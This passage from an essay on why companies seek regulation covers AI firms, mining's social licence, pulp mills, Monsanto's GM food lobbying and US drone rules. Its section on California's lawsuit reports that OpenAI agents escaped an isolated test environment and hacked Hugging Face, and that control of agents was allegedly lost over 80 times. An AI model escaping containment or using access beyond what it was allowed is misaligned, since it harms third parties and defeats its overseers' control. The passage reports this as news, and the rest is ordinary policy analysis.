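Amodei's other main reason is competition. Suppose two companies each decide whether to test carefully or rush a product to market. The first number in each cell is the first company's gain, and the second is its competitor's.

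| | Competitor tests carefully | Competitor rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests carefully | 7, 7 | 2, 9 |
| Company rushes | 9, 2 | 5, 5 |

Each company gains more by rushing, whatever its competitor does, so both rush and get 5. Each would get 7 if both tested carefully, but neither can bring that about alone. A law requiring this of both gets them 7 without putting either at a disadvantage. Altman made a similar point when he wrote that monitoring and other safety measures have significant costs and that the slower pace would be worth them.

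Members of a cartel could describe their situation with the same table. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also acknowledges that some kinds of coordination raise legal difficulties and need government support, presumably because competitors that agree to limit their products can break competition law. Whether the public benefits depends on why careful testing is worth 7 and not 5. The extra value could come from preventing disasters, which would also help the public, from letting companies spend less and keep customers waiting for better products, which would hurt the public, or from both.

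### Testing the explanation

The argument that established companies want rules to hold back rivals is strongest where they propose to run the regulation themselves. Musk suggested that competitors get a week or two to examine each new model before its release, because they understand the technology and have an incentive to find faults. If this were compulsory, a newcomer would have to show its product to its most powerful competitors before selling it. Hassabis proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry and modelled on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Satya Nadella of Microsoft objected that a handful of organisations must not control the process. Amodei would leave testing to a government agency or to private bodies that the government authorises and inspects, which would give established companies less control.

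Rules that apply only above a size threshold don't fit well with the idea that established companies want rules to hold back rivals. The licence Altman proposed in 2023, SB 53 and Amodei's testing proposal would all spare most small developers. Stigler's evidence suggests one reply, which is that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market and use it to win concessions. For instance, the 1959 oil import quotas gave the smallest refineries 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest 3.8%. But leaders of large AI companies proposed exemptions themselves rather than leaving lawmakers to add them.

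Among companies above a threshold, larger ones still have an advantage. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it adds 20% to the budget of a developer that spends $100 million a year on training, but only 0.4% if the developer spends $5 billion. Relative to budget, the burden is heaviest for a challenger that has only just become large enough for the rule to apply. Established companies could still want to hold back that kind of challenger, although this is a much narrower motive than wanting to suppress small companies in general.

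Opposition from leading companies is harder to interpret. Huang would probably sell fewer chips if his customers slowed down, regardless of how that affected competition between them. Meta is not among the four companies that Berkowitz calls the biggest AI labs, and a company that is trying to catch up might fear that a slowdown would lock in the current ranking. But if support is taken to show that a company wants to hold others back, and opposition to show that it fears being held back, almost any position fits. The explanation can be tested only if someone says in advance which companies a rule would favour. For SB 1047, one would have predicted that Google and OpenAI, which had more money to cover the cost, would support the bill more than Anthropic did, but the opposite happened.

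People who own no AI company have no competitors to burden, and they might pay higher prices if a rule drove some developers out. Yet *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most Americans want stricter rules, and that about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats think AI is developing too fast. These members of the public are closer to Yandle's Baptists, and a self-interested company would find them useful allies. They are also watching more closely than voters watched truck weights or oil quotas, which should make it harder for companies to win rules that serve only themselves.

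Most executives in Just Capital's survey work for organisations that use AI but don't develop leading models. These organisations could gain from AI rules that burden smaller competitors in their own industries, but not from rules that reduce the number of developers they can buy from.

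## Do companies accept rules to keep public permission to operate?

A company can also gain from rules that don't affect its competitors. A mine or a seed company may hold every permit it needs and still lose its business if neighbours block the road, shoppers boycott the product or politicians respond to public anger with a ban. Its licence to operate is the informal acceptance that protects it from such losses. If binding rules help keep that acceptance, a company that expects large profits from a technology has a reason to support the rules even when they cost it money.

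### An industry phrase for public consent

Many accounts credit the phrase "social licence to operate" to James Cooney, an executive at the Canadian gold-mining company Placer Dome, who used it at a World Bank meeting in March 1997. The year before, a dam holding mine waste had failed at one of the company's mines in the Philippines, and toxic mud had buried a village. According to *The Social Licence to Operate*, Cooney had noticed that local communities, sometimes with help from international campaigners, could disrupt a mine or impose serious costs on it even when the company obeyed the law and had the national government's support.

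Vanclay (2026) shows in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’* that the phrase is older than that. A Shell director and the head of an Australian bank both used it in the summer of 1996, and an American doctoral thesis that year applied it to colleges. British business people were using the shorter "licence to operate" in the same sense by 1993. Mark Goyder, who ran an inquiry into the future of British companies, recalls hearing the idea in 1992 from a former managing director of BP, who told him it was common in the extractive industries. So the phrase may have originated in mining or oil after all, though Vanclay could not establish who coined it.

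Goyder wrote in 1993 that a community dissatisfied with business "may decide to regulate", and that companies able to show good results could avoid this. On that view, companies behave well to keep rules away, so the wish for public acceptance could lead a company to oppose binding rules as easily as to support them. Anyone who uses the wish for public acceptance to explain support for rules therefore has to say why voluntary good behaviour would not be enough.

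Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, consultants to the mining industry, described acceptance as a ladder in 2011.

| Level | How local people treat the project | What the company needs to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence withheld or withdrawn | They reject it | |
| Acceptance | They tolerate it | Legitimacy: it deals with people according to their own rules of the game |
| Approval | They support it | Credibility: it negotiates clear agreements about who is responsible for what |
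| Identification | They regard it as partly their own | Trust: the two sides have worked together and are willing to depend on each other |

Binding rules could help a company's credibility, because an inspector can check whether it does what it agreed to do. They are less likely to make people feel that a mine is partly theirs.

Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, criticise the idea of a social licence, arguing that mining companies adopted it in response to opposition, to keep the industry viable. In their view, it made companies pay more attention to social issues but offered no shared plan for development and no way to restore the confidence of people whom mines had harmed. Vanclay defends the idea as a useful metaphor, but he agrees that a company cannot just assert that it has a social licence, and adds that a lack of protest does not prove that a community has granted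 one.

Their criticism implies that the phrase is a better guide to what companies do than to what communities want. A company concerned mainly with its own survival will accept rules that calm opposition, even if other rules would protect people better.

### Why high hopes make a company cautious

Suppose a company expects to earn 1,000 from a technology if there is no scandal, but sees a 10% chance that a scandal will lead to a ban or boycott and wipe out those earnings. Rules that cost the company 30 would halve that chance. They would raise its expected profit from 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 to 0.95 × 1,000 − 30 = 920, so the company should accept them. A company that expected to earn only 400 would see its expected profit fall from 360 to 350, so it should resist. The rules raise expected profit only if the company expects to earn more than 600 without a scandal, so the more optimistic company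 is more willing to be regulated.

This result depends on the rules having a fixed cost. Rules that mainly cause delay may instead take a share of profits. A rule that cost 6% of profits would leave the company with an expected 0.95 × 940, or 893, less than the 900 it could expect without the rule. Any company would lose money under that rule, and the most optimistic company would lose the most.

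The sum also doesn't explain why the company would want a law when it could take the same precautions by itself. One reason is that the public often judges an industry as a whole. Suppose the 10% chance comes from five similar companies, each adding two percentage points, because a disaster at any one would turn people against all five. If a single company spends 30 to halve its own risk, the total falls only to 9%, and the company saves 10, which is less than it spent. If a law makes all five spend the 30, the total falls to 5% and each saves 50. Each should therefore want the law, though none would act alone. They gain from their competitors' precautions, and would gain just as much if those precautions cost the competitors nothing.

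### Pulp mills that did more than the law required

The paper pulp industry, which has serious pollution and unreliable profits, provides good evidence that companies pay for public acceptance. In *Social License and Environment Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) studied 14 bleached pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They conducted about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, campaigners and others, and collected water pollution data at most of the mills. All the mills used the same production technology, so technical differences were less likely to explain why some polluted less.

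On average, the mills released 37% of the water pollutants that their permits allowed, partly to leave a margin of safety. But one mill also spent $13 million on controlling odours, which the law did not require. Complaints about its smell had fallen from 300–350 a year to about 50 in the year researchers interviewed its managers. Managers said they feared bad publicity more than legal penalties.

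One pulp company accepted a stricter limit on dioxin, a toxic by-product of bleaching with chlorine, to protect its reputation. When it renewed its waste water permit in 1991, local people suspected it of making a private deal with the government over dioxin. The company disliked the new limit but decided that an appeal would send the wrong message. It said that every other pulp company in the state appealed. Public acceptance can also help a company negotiate with regulators. A manager at another company said that support from environmental groups had helped it settle a dispute over a contaminated site, saving it millions of dollars.

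Companies that neglect public opinion may face stricter rules anyway. In 1988 scientists found dioxin in shellfish near pulp mills in British Columbia, and Greenpeace campaigned against the industry. The provincial government tightened its rules the next year, and in 1991 it ordered mills to eliminate discharges of chlorinated compounds by the end of 2002. Between 1991 and 1998 the highest discharge from any mill in the province fell from 6 kilograms per ton of pulp to about 0.7. Campaigners had also organised a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany, so the law was not the only cause of the fall.

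Two mills in one American state had the same laws and regulators, but one was cleaner than the other. The cleaner mill stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of downtown offices and several environmental groups. The dirtier one was the main employer in a small company town, although its parent company probably had more money to spend. This fits the idea that mills respond to the risk of losing public acceptance. The comparison doesn't show whether companies with higher hopes respond more, since neither mill expected a great new market.

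The managers were describing their own motives, and people like to present themselves as good neighbours. Gunningham and colleagues could not measure the pressure on each mill, and they chose three of the mills for their reputation for excellence. But the interviews were anonymous, and the managers' explanations fit spending that is otherwise hard to explain. The journal version, *Social license and environmental protection* (2004), concludes that legal threats and a sense of duty to obey the law cannot fully explain such behaviour, and that the interplay of social pressure and economic constraint explains it better.

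The paper company Champion spent $330 million on a mill in North Carolina and cut its chlorinated emissions far below the level that the federal regulator later required. Then pulp prices fell, and the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors. Champion sold it in 1999. Gunningham and colleagues found that investors and lenders do not encourage such costly measures unless a law requires competitors to spend similar amounts. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer a law to voluntary action when public expectations become expensive to meet.

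### Monsanto asks for regulation

The history of genetic engineering offers a longer test, because one of its leading companies first asked for regulation and later worked to remove it. The story begins in 1970, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, told the biologist Robert Pollack that her laboratory planned to put genes from a monkey virus into E. coli, bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus could cause cancer in rodents, and Pollack feared that the experiment might create a cancer-causing microbe that could spread between people. His argument with Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, started a worldwide debate among biologists.

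In 1975 leading researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They recommended that biologists avoid some experiments and follow strict rules in others, and a committee at the US National Institutes of Health reviewed research projects. Hundreds of experiments then showed that added genes usually weakened bacteria. By the mid-1980s the institutes had lifted the restrictions, and Pollack himself was satisfied. Drug companies later used the technique to make human insulin, a hepatitis B vaccine and many other products. Asilomar shows that people with high hopes for a technology can accept limits on it, but these were researchers who feared real harm, so it is weak evidence about whether companies accept rules to protect their profits.

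In late 1986, when the Reagan administration was removing rules from many industries, four executives from Monsanto, the leading company in agricultural biotechnology, visited Vice President George Bush and asked for rules on genetically modified food. "There were no products at the time," recalled Leonard Guarraia, one of the four. "But we bugged him for regulation." The executives thought that government guidelines would reassure a nervous public, and that without them consumers might reject the technology and ruin a multibillion-dollar investment. This account comes from *Biotechnology Food* (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001), a New York Times investigation based on company records, court documents and interviews.

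Monsanto's lobbying had begun earlier. In June 1986 the government published a framework that divided authority over biotechnology among the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Department of Agriculture and the FDA, mostly under existing laws. The head of the EPA had at first doubted that his agency should have any role in regulating field tests. According to people at an early meeting, Monsanto's executives changed his mind by raising the prospect of congressional hearings about crops that produce their own pesticides.

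A working draft of Monsanto's strategy, dated 13 October 1986, listed its main challenges as organised opposition from environmental groups, opportunism among politicians and reporters' ignorance of biotechnology. The company planned to recruit its critics as regular advisers. Fourteen years later, former executives said they had been confident the foods were safe overall but had thought concerns about allergens, toxins and the environment were reasonable. Such recollections can be self-serving, but the draft, written at the time, supports them.

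### How the company changed course

Two early products damaged the industry's reputation. One was a hormone that made cows produce more milk. Monsanto chose to start with it over the objections of executives who feared an outcry about a food that children drink. Earle Harbison, then the company's president, later called the choice a mistake. The hormone helped farmers but had no visible benefit for shoppers.

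Another company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, tested modified bacteria meant to protect crops from frost. EPA guidelines required the company to classify the bacteria as a pesticide, with frost as the pest. The safety rules made the product look dangerous when workers sprayed strawberry and potato plants in California in 1987 and photographs of scientists in protective suits and respirators appeared around the world.

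In the early 1990s, Robert Shapiro took over Monsanto's biotechnology strategy and abandoned the slow approach. He believed modified crops could help change the world and bring excellent profits. The company now argued that science had shown the safety worries to be baseless. On 26 May 1992, Vice President Dan Quayle announced that companies could sell most modified foods without government approval and decide for themselves whether to test them. The government ruled out special labels, arguing that they might mislead shoppers into thinking there was something to fear. Some FDA scientists objected. One, Louis Pribyl, wrote that companies had no data to support their claim that the technique had no unintended effects of concern.

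The expected-value calculation helps explain the reversal. Nothing suggests that Monsanto's leaders expected less from biotechnology in 1992 than in 1986, and Shapiro may have expected more. But they had come to think that public rejection was unlikely, and delay had become expensive because dozens of products were ready for sale. Optimism gives a company a reason to accept rules only while it also fears losing its market.

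After Quayle's announcement, the activist Jeremy Rifkin, who had campaigned against genetic engineering for over a decade, won support from small groups in more than 30 countries. He said mobilising people would have been harder if the FDA had required tests and labels. In 2000, food companies had to recall taco shells containing StarLink, a genetically modified maize that regulators had not approved for people to eat. Monsanto merged with a drug company, and Shapiro admitted that Monsanto had been guilty of "condescension or indeed arrogance".

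Eichenwald and colleagues trace much of the damage to the 1992 decision, but several of their sources had reasons to support that account. Rifkin was describing his own success, and Harbison and Will Carpenter, the former head of biotechnology strategy, were defending the approach that Shapiro had dropped. European farmers also distrusted modified food before 1992, so Harbison had already begun to turn the company's attention to Asia and Africa. In the United States, where the loose policy applied, the technology did well commercially. By 2001 more than half of American grocery products may have contained modified ingredients. The policy probably helped campaigners recruit supporters, but the industry kept its home market.

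### Why strict European rules did not win acceptance

Rules were not enough to secure public permission for genetically modified food in Europe. The European Community adopted a law in 1990 requiring official approval before anyone released a modified organism. Yet from October 1998 the EU approved no new modified crops for more than five years. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food supply. The EU adopted such rules in 2003 and resumed approvals in 2004, but many governments kept voting against new crops. Since 2015 each government has been able to ban growing them on its own territory.

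The social psychologist George Gaskell and his colleagues used the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, to study why people supported biotechnology. In the 1996 survey, people were willing to accept some risk from an application if they thought it useful and morally acceptable. Those who thought it morally wrong tended to oppose it however useful or safe they believed it to be. In a 2004 paper, the researchers argued that many Europeans rejected genetically modified food more because they saw no benefit in it than because they thought it dangerous.

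Rules could do little to make shoppers accept modified food because the first modified crops offered them almost no benefit. The crops resisted insects or weedkillers, which saved farmers work and money, but the food looked and tasted the same and was seldom noticeably cheaper. In the model used earlier, rules can raise the realised share of a benefit, but this makes no difference when there is no benefit. A shopper who gains nothing from modified tomato paste has no reason to accept even a very small risk. Medicines from the same technique had an obvious benefit for patients and met much less resistance.

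Trust in the regulators was also weak. In 1996 the British government admitted that a fatal brain disease in people was probably linked to eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease", after years of assurances that beef was safe. The first shipments of modified soya arrived from the United States the same year. A 1999 comparison by Gaskell and colleagues found that Americans trusted their regulators more than Europeans trusted theirs, although American rules on modified food were looser. The FDA may have benefited from its reputation for controlling medicines. If so, people were responding more to the regulator's record than to the strictness of a particular law.

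Labeling rules also unexpectedly led many European supermarkets to remove genetically modified ingredients from their products to avoid having to label them, so shoppers had little chance to get used to the food. Labels can help a product that some people want by giving them a choice, but they can drive a product off the market when nobody is asking for it.

Timing may matter too. Europe adopted some of its strictest measures after the public had turned against the technology, so they could look like an admission that the earlier system had failed. American researchers accepted limits at Asilomar before they had any products to defend, and lifted them once they had evidence about the risks. Europe's experience does not prove that early rules would have worked better, because it already had an approval law before the first modified foods reached its shops.

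The EU has since moved towards looser rules for gene editing, a newer technique that can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited organisms fell under the strict law on genetically modified organisms. Scientists and seed companies objected, and in 2023 the European Commission proposed exempting many gene-edited plants. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments provisionally agreed to exempt plants from most of the law if they have a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers would not qualify. Seeds of exempt plants would carry a label, but food made from the plants would not.

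Seed companies wanted this exemption, which suggests that they had not found strict rules useful for winning public acceptance. The exemption does not cover weedkiller tolerance, one of the traits that made the first generation of modified crops unpopular. The agreement could therefore test whether people accept gene-edited food more readily when they see a purpose in it, such as drought resistance.

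### Data centres and consent to AI

The closest match to a mine in the AI industry is the data centre, which needs land, electricity and often water from the place where it stands. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, including 31% who strongly opposed them, while 21% were in favour and 30% were neutral. A developer would be unwise to count the neutral group as supporters, for the reason Vanclay gives about communities that don't protest.

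People also see the benefits and drawbacks of AI in different places. In the same survey, most people expected AI to help medical research, but only 14% expected it to have a good effect on household utility bills. Someone can want the medical discoveries and still oppose a nearby data centre that helps produce them. Researchers have found a similar gap with wind power. Most people support it in general, but projects often meet opposition where a company wants to build. The operators of one pulp mill that Gunningham and colleagues studied feared they might have to cut back because local people thought the mill wasted scarce water. Data-centre owners could reasonably have the same worry.

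A company in that position has a reason to accept conditions on electricity prices, water use or local taxes, but much less reason to accept tests of AI models, which would not help a neighbour worried about a power bill. Even on local conditions, the executives in Just Capital's survey were much less willing than the public to give up special tax breaks, so many evidently did not think they needed to meet that demand yet.

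People in Britain's technology industry talk directly about public permission. *Technology companies need to do more to build their social licence* (2026), a guest article for the trade association techUK, reports that 28% of people in the UK believed AI would transform lives for the better, down from 32% a year earlier. The average in the United States, Japan and the EU was 38%. The article recommends explaining the benefits with concrete examples, such as quicker doctors' appointments, and strengthening safeguards against the harms people fear. It draws on interviews and polls by the consultancy FGS Global.

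People who talk about public permission do not always support binding rules. In another account of the same research, IMD's *How to close the great divide in a rewired world* (2026), an executive at the consultancy observes that leaders talk about productivity and "lighter regulation", while 70% of the public expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. She mainly recommends clearer communication and more responsible leadership. Her advice resembles Goyder's 1993 version of the licence, in which a company earns public support to avoid regulation. It is also open to Owen and Kemp's objection that the idea serves companies first.

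Public bodies in Britain face a similar problem, although they have no profits to protect. Nesta, a research and innovation foundation, surveyed 2,050 UK adults with the polling company Opinium in November 2025. Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* reports that 41% leaned towards the view that AI was dangerous or unproven and should not be used in the public sector, while 29% thought it could transform services and should be widely used. Asked how to judge an AI tool, 46% put public support ahead of financial considerations and 18% put finance first.

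People were more favourable when they learned about a specific tool. In the poll, 34% opposed AI in social care and 29% supported it. But in a separate exercise, people discussed a note-taking tool for social workers, and 83% felt positively about it. These participants had information and time that poll respondents lacked, and may also have found a note-taker less alarming than "AI in social care". Nesta runs a scheme that assesses tools in this way, so it has an interest in the result. Still, the contrast resembles the history of biotechnology, in which people accepted modified insulin more easily than modified food.

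### California's case against OpenAI

An AI company can lose public permission through the courts as well as through local protest. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its agents broke out of a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta argues OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and was therefore a "public nuisance" under state law. He also accuses the company of misleading people about safety, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

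The demand for profits closely matches the expected-value calculation, because a company that has earned more from risky conduct stands to lose more. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If a court agreed, companies developing similar models would have a stronger reason to spend money on prevention, and perhaps to ask for a clear legal standard for how much prevention is enough.

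OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would work with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards. One would expect this response from a company that shares its reputation with its competitors, because if people blame AI companies in general for the attack, better conduct by OpenAI alone will not restore their confidence. But a company that wanted its competitors to face the costs it now had to bear might say the same thing.

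Other allegations fit the licence explanation less well. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions 80 known incidents. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of them all and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted letters. The court has not ruled on these claims. If they are true, OpenAI publicly supported safety rules while withholding information from an official trying to enforce existing law.

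Companies facing a lawsuit often disclose as little as they can, because opponents may use whatever they release. Such secrecy would not prove that a company's support for rules is insincere. But several pulp-mill managers had concluded that secrecy destroys trust, and one said his mill had a "zero bank account" of goodwill to draw on when trouble came. A company that cared mainly about public acceptance would have strong reasons to be open, which it would have to weigh against its lawyers' advice.

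### Telling this motive from the wish to burden rivals

Companies may support the same law to protect their public acceptance or to hold back competitors, and many probably want both. In some situations, though, the two motives lead to different choices.

| Situation | A company protecting public acceptance | A company trying to burden rivals |
|---|---|---|
| It could take a precaution that binds nobody else | Often takes it, if the public will notice | Has no reason to take it |
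| It has almost no competitors | Still wants rules that reassure the public | Gains little from rules |
| The government offers to pay small rivals' costs of complying | Still supports the rule | Loses interest in the rule |
| A small rival could cause a disaster | Wants the rule to cover it | Wants to cover it even if it is harmless |
| The public stops worrying | Loses interest in the rule | Still supports the rule |

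Odour control at the pulp mills passes the first of these tests, because no competitor had to pay for it. The mills' reluctance to make very expensive improvements unless competitors had to do the same is harder to interpret. Such a company wants its competitors to pay as much as it does, not more. If the law required the same equipment at every mill, the company's only gain would be that it could satisfy the public without falling behind.

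Monsanto's behaviour in 1986 also fits a wish for public acceptance better than a wish to keep out competitors. It had no market share to defend because it had no modified foods on sale, and its internal draft expressed concern about environmental groups, politicians and reporters. Expensive tests would have burdened small seed companies and university laboratories more, so Monsanto might also have expected an advantage over them. But in 1992, when its products were nearly ready and a barrier to newcomers would have been most useful, it pushed to have the rules removed. A company that valued the rules mainly as a barrier would have tried to keep them, unless it thought getting to market quickly was worth more.

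For AI the evidence is mixed. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace two months after the Hugging Face attack, as companies worried about public anger might do, but the attack also gave them new reasons to fear real harm. Anthropic's decision to delay its own models did not restrict its competitors, and the exemptions for small developers that both companies have supported also fit poorly with a wish to burden rivals. But the exemptions are an odd way to keep public permission, since a small company's disaster could damage everyone's reputation. They make more sense if the companies believe that only the largest models could cause a disaster serious enough to turn the public against AI.

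Internal documents would be better evidence than public statements. The Monsanto draft is persuasive because executives wrote it for one another, long before anyone asked them to justify their strategy. If California's case gets far enough that each side must hand over records, those records could show whether OpenAI's executives discussed safety rules mainly as a way to prevent harm, keep public support or slow down other companies.

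## Why did drone companies press for rules?

Drone companies had a more direct reason to want rules than Monsanto or an AI developer did. Until the mid-2010s, almost nobody in the United States could legally fly a drone for money. A 2007 policy notice from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*, barred anyone from operating an unmanned aircraft "without specific authority".

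Public bodies such as the military could get FAA authority to fly drones for particular operations, and the FAA had granted it more than 50 times in two years. A company needed an airworthiness certificate, as it would for any other aircraft. The FAA was issuing only experimental certificates, which did not allow paid flights, and had issued five. Hobbyists could fly under voluntary guidance from 1981, but the FAA said this did not cover businesses. Someone could therefore photograph a field from a small drone for fun, but not for a farmer who paid for the picture. Drone companies wanted a rule that would allow such paid flights.

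### From exemptions to general rules

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to open the national airspace to drones, and let it exempt individual companies in the meantime. By September 2014 only the oil company BP had such an exemption, for a small area of Alaska (Fortune, 2014). That month the FAA exempted six film and television companies (U.S. Department of Transportation, *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces FAA Exemptions for Commercial UAS*, 2014). Hollywood's trade association had organised the applications. The companies offered to use licensed pilots, keep the drones in sight and fly only over closed sets. The FAA accepted these terms, required an inspection before each flight and banned flying at night.

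Drone companies could instead have argued that no law stopped them. In February 2014 the FAA denied that commercial flights were a "gray area", according to FLYING Magazine's *FAA Busts Top Seven Myths about Drones* (2014). Six days later a judge threw out the agency's fine against a drone pilot, Raphael Pirker, ruling in part that the FAA's 2007 notice gave it no power over model aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board reversed that decision in November. A film studio with insurers to satisfy probably had more to gain from permission with conditions than from a legal gap that might close within months.

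By then 40 more companies were waiting for exemptions. In 2016 the FAA replaced most of this case-by-case work with Part 107, a general rule for commercial drones under 55 pounds. Any company could now fly one if it met the conditions, which included using a certified pilot who normally had to keep the drone in sight.

That last condition makes it hard to deliver parcels or inspect long pipelines. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects the rule to matter most for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. Congress had wanted the proposal by September 2024 and set 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the final rule. As of 3 December, the White House office that reviews regulations had held the text since 10 July without releasing it, according to Ryan (2026), in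 *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

Part 108 would let drone operators do more while placing new requirements on other people. In some circumstances, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. The FAA reopened comments on this in January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule* describes several respondents who wanted all low-flying crewed aircraft to carry tracking equipment, and a smaller group who thought drone operators should pay for avoiding collisions. In its *APA Comments* (2025), the privacy group EPIC asked the FAA to consider surveillance if drone flights were "to thrive". So some of those asking for stricter conditions also accepted that drones would spread.

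### What each year without rules would cost

The drone industry's trade association, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), combined optimism with a demand for rules in its 2013 report, *The Economic Impact of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration in the United States*. It forecast more than 70,000 new jobs in the first three years after drones gained access to the airspace, 103,776 by 2025, and $82.1 billion of economic activity between 2015 and 2025. It blamed "the lack of a regulatory structure" for holding the industry back, and listed new FAA rules first among the conditions for its forecast.

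AUVSI wanted some rules but not others, so asking its members whether they wanted more or less regulation would have revealed little. Its state forecasts assumed that no state had passed laws restricting drones, and it warned that states with favourable rules would draw jobs away from the others. It also attributed the cost of having no federal rules to "government interference or inaction".

AUVSI estimated that each year of delay would cost the country more than $10 billion. It expected sales to double in the second year, grow by half in the third and then grow by 5% a year. With that growth, its totals imply about $2.3 billion of activity in 2015 and $10.1 billion in 2025. The cost of delay matches the 2025 figure because starting a year late shifts all the activity back a year, which pushes the largest year out of the forecast period. If the industry later caught up, the loss would be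 smaller.

The forecast rested on thin evidence. AUVSI interviewed 30 industry experts by telephone and compared American farmland with Japan's, where farmers had used unmanned aircraft for two decades. The two methods produced estimates of 150,000 and 165,000 drones sold to farms each year, and AUVSI used 100,000 to be cautious.

Nobody can check the jobs total by simply counting jobs, because it includes the grocery clerks, barbers and teachers whose jobs would depend on drone workers' spending. But several of the assumptions behind the total were wrong. AUVSI assumed that drones would gain access to the airspace in 2015, but Part 107 came a year later, and the rule for longer flights was still unfinished when the forecast period ended. AUVSI also expected 34,000 manufacturing jobs in the first three years, but by 2020 a Chinese company, DJI, had more than 60% of the commercial market,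 according to *17 Days Left to Comment on Remote ID for Drones*.

AUVSI was still citing the forecast in 2021, four years after the first 70,000 jobs should have existed. In a court filing, *Brief of the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International as Amicus Curiae* (2021), it wrote that drones "will create hundreds of thousands of jobs". The missing rules may explain the delay, but the market may also have been smaller than AUVSI thought. Because the forecast depended on the rules, AUVSI could blame any shortfall on the FAA.

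### Who backed remote identification

The rule that most divided drone users requires drones to broadcast their identity and location in flight. The FAA's draft of December 2019 would also have required most drones to connect to the internet and send the same data to a private service. The draft drew 45,468 comments by the deadline, about ten times as many as the draft of Part 107, according to Aviation Week's *Drone Remote ID Draft Rule Draws 45,000+ Comments* (2020). Thousands of the comments were probably based on templates from hobby groups.

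The Commercial Drone Alliance, whose members included AT&T, Ford and Alphabet's delivery company Wing, was generally positive about the draft rule on Remote ID and opposed any exemption for hobbyists, who owned most of the registered drones. Hobbyists protested outside the FAA's headquarters. One of them, Tyler Brennan, employed 25 people at his shop, RaceDayQuads, and expected the rule to put him out of business. DJI said it strongly supported Remote ID, but not in the form the draft rule proposed.

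The FAA's final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (January 2021), dropped the internet requirement. Reichmann (2021), in *Network Remote ID Notable Exclusion from FAA UAS Rules*, reports that this disappointed Wing, which wanted a choice between internet and broadcast identification. Wing argued that anyone following a drone's broadcast could work out which homes received parcels and when.

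When Brennan sued the FAA over its remote identification rule, the trade group AUVSI took the agency's side. It told the court that overturning the rule would delay other drone rules by "months, if not years". It also pointed out that remote identification had already allowed the FAA to permit flights over crowds. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022). *D.C. Circuit Upholds Drone Remote ID Rule*, from the law firm that represented AUVSI, attributes the industry's broad support for the rule to the wider operations it would make possible.

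The identification rule helped companies and hurt hobbyists because the law had treated them differently until then. Companies needed permission for almost everything they hoped to do, so carrying an identification device was worthwhile if it let them do more. Congress had largely stopped the FAA from regulating hobby drones until 2018, so hobbyists could already fly and got nothing new in return for the device.

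A desire to raise rivals' costs explains little of this dispute. Hobbyists did not compete with Wing, and DJI, which could have spread the cost over more drones than anyone else, called the draft "deeply flawed". But an internet requirement would have brought business to mobile networks such as AT&T, and the price of a data plan was one of the hobbyists' main complaints. The Alliance's wish to cover hobbyists fits the licence explanation better, since a collision caused by a hobbyist could turn the public or the FAA against commercial drones too.

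### Restrictions on Chinese drones

Drone users reacted very differently to rules that would only take products off the market. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, proposed to restrict imports and sales of certain foreign-made drones it had previously approved. The proposal covers models with features the FCC calls "military-grade", including thermal cameras, docking stations and crop sprayers. People would still be able to use drones they already own.

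*FCC "Military-Grade" Drone Proposal Draws Overwhelming Opposition in Public Comments* (McNabb, 2026) reports that 3,770 of 3,824 readable comments opposed the proposal and 16 supported it. The Pilot Institute, a training company that also filed a comment against the proposal, did the count. People who write to regulators are not a random sample, and DroneXL (2026) adds that most of these commenters answered only the one or two questions that affected their own work. Even so, many of them earn a living from drones, and few commercial users seem to want this kind of regulation.

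American manufacturers would gain from the restrictions whether or not they asked for them, because DJI would lose sales. Small mapping firms, farmers and police forces that rely on DJI's drones would have fewer models to choose from, while American drone policy would have given large operators more freedom to fly.

### What the public wanted

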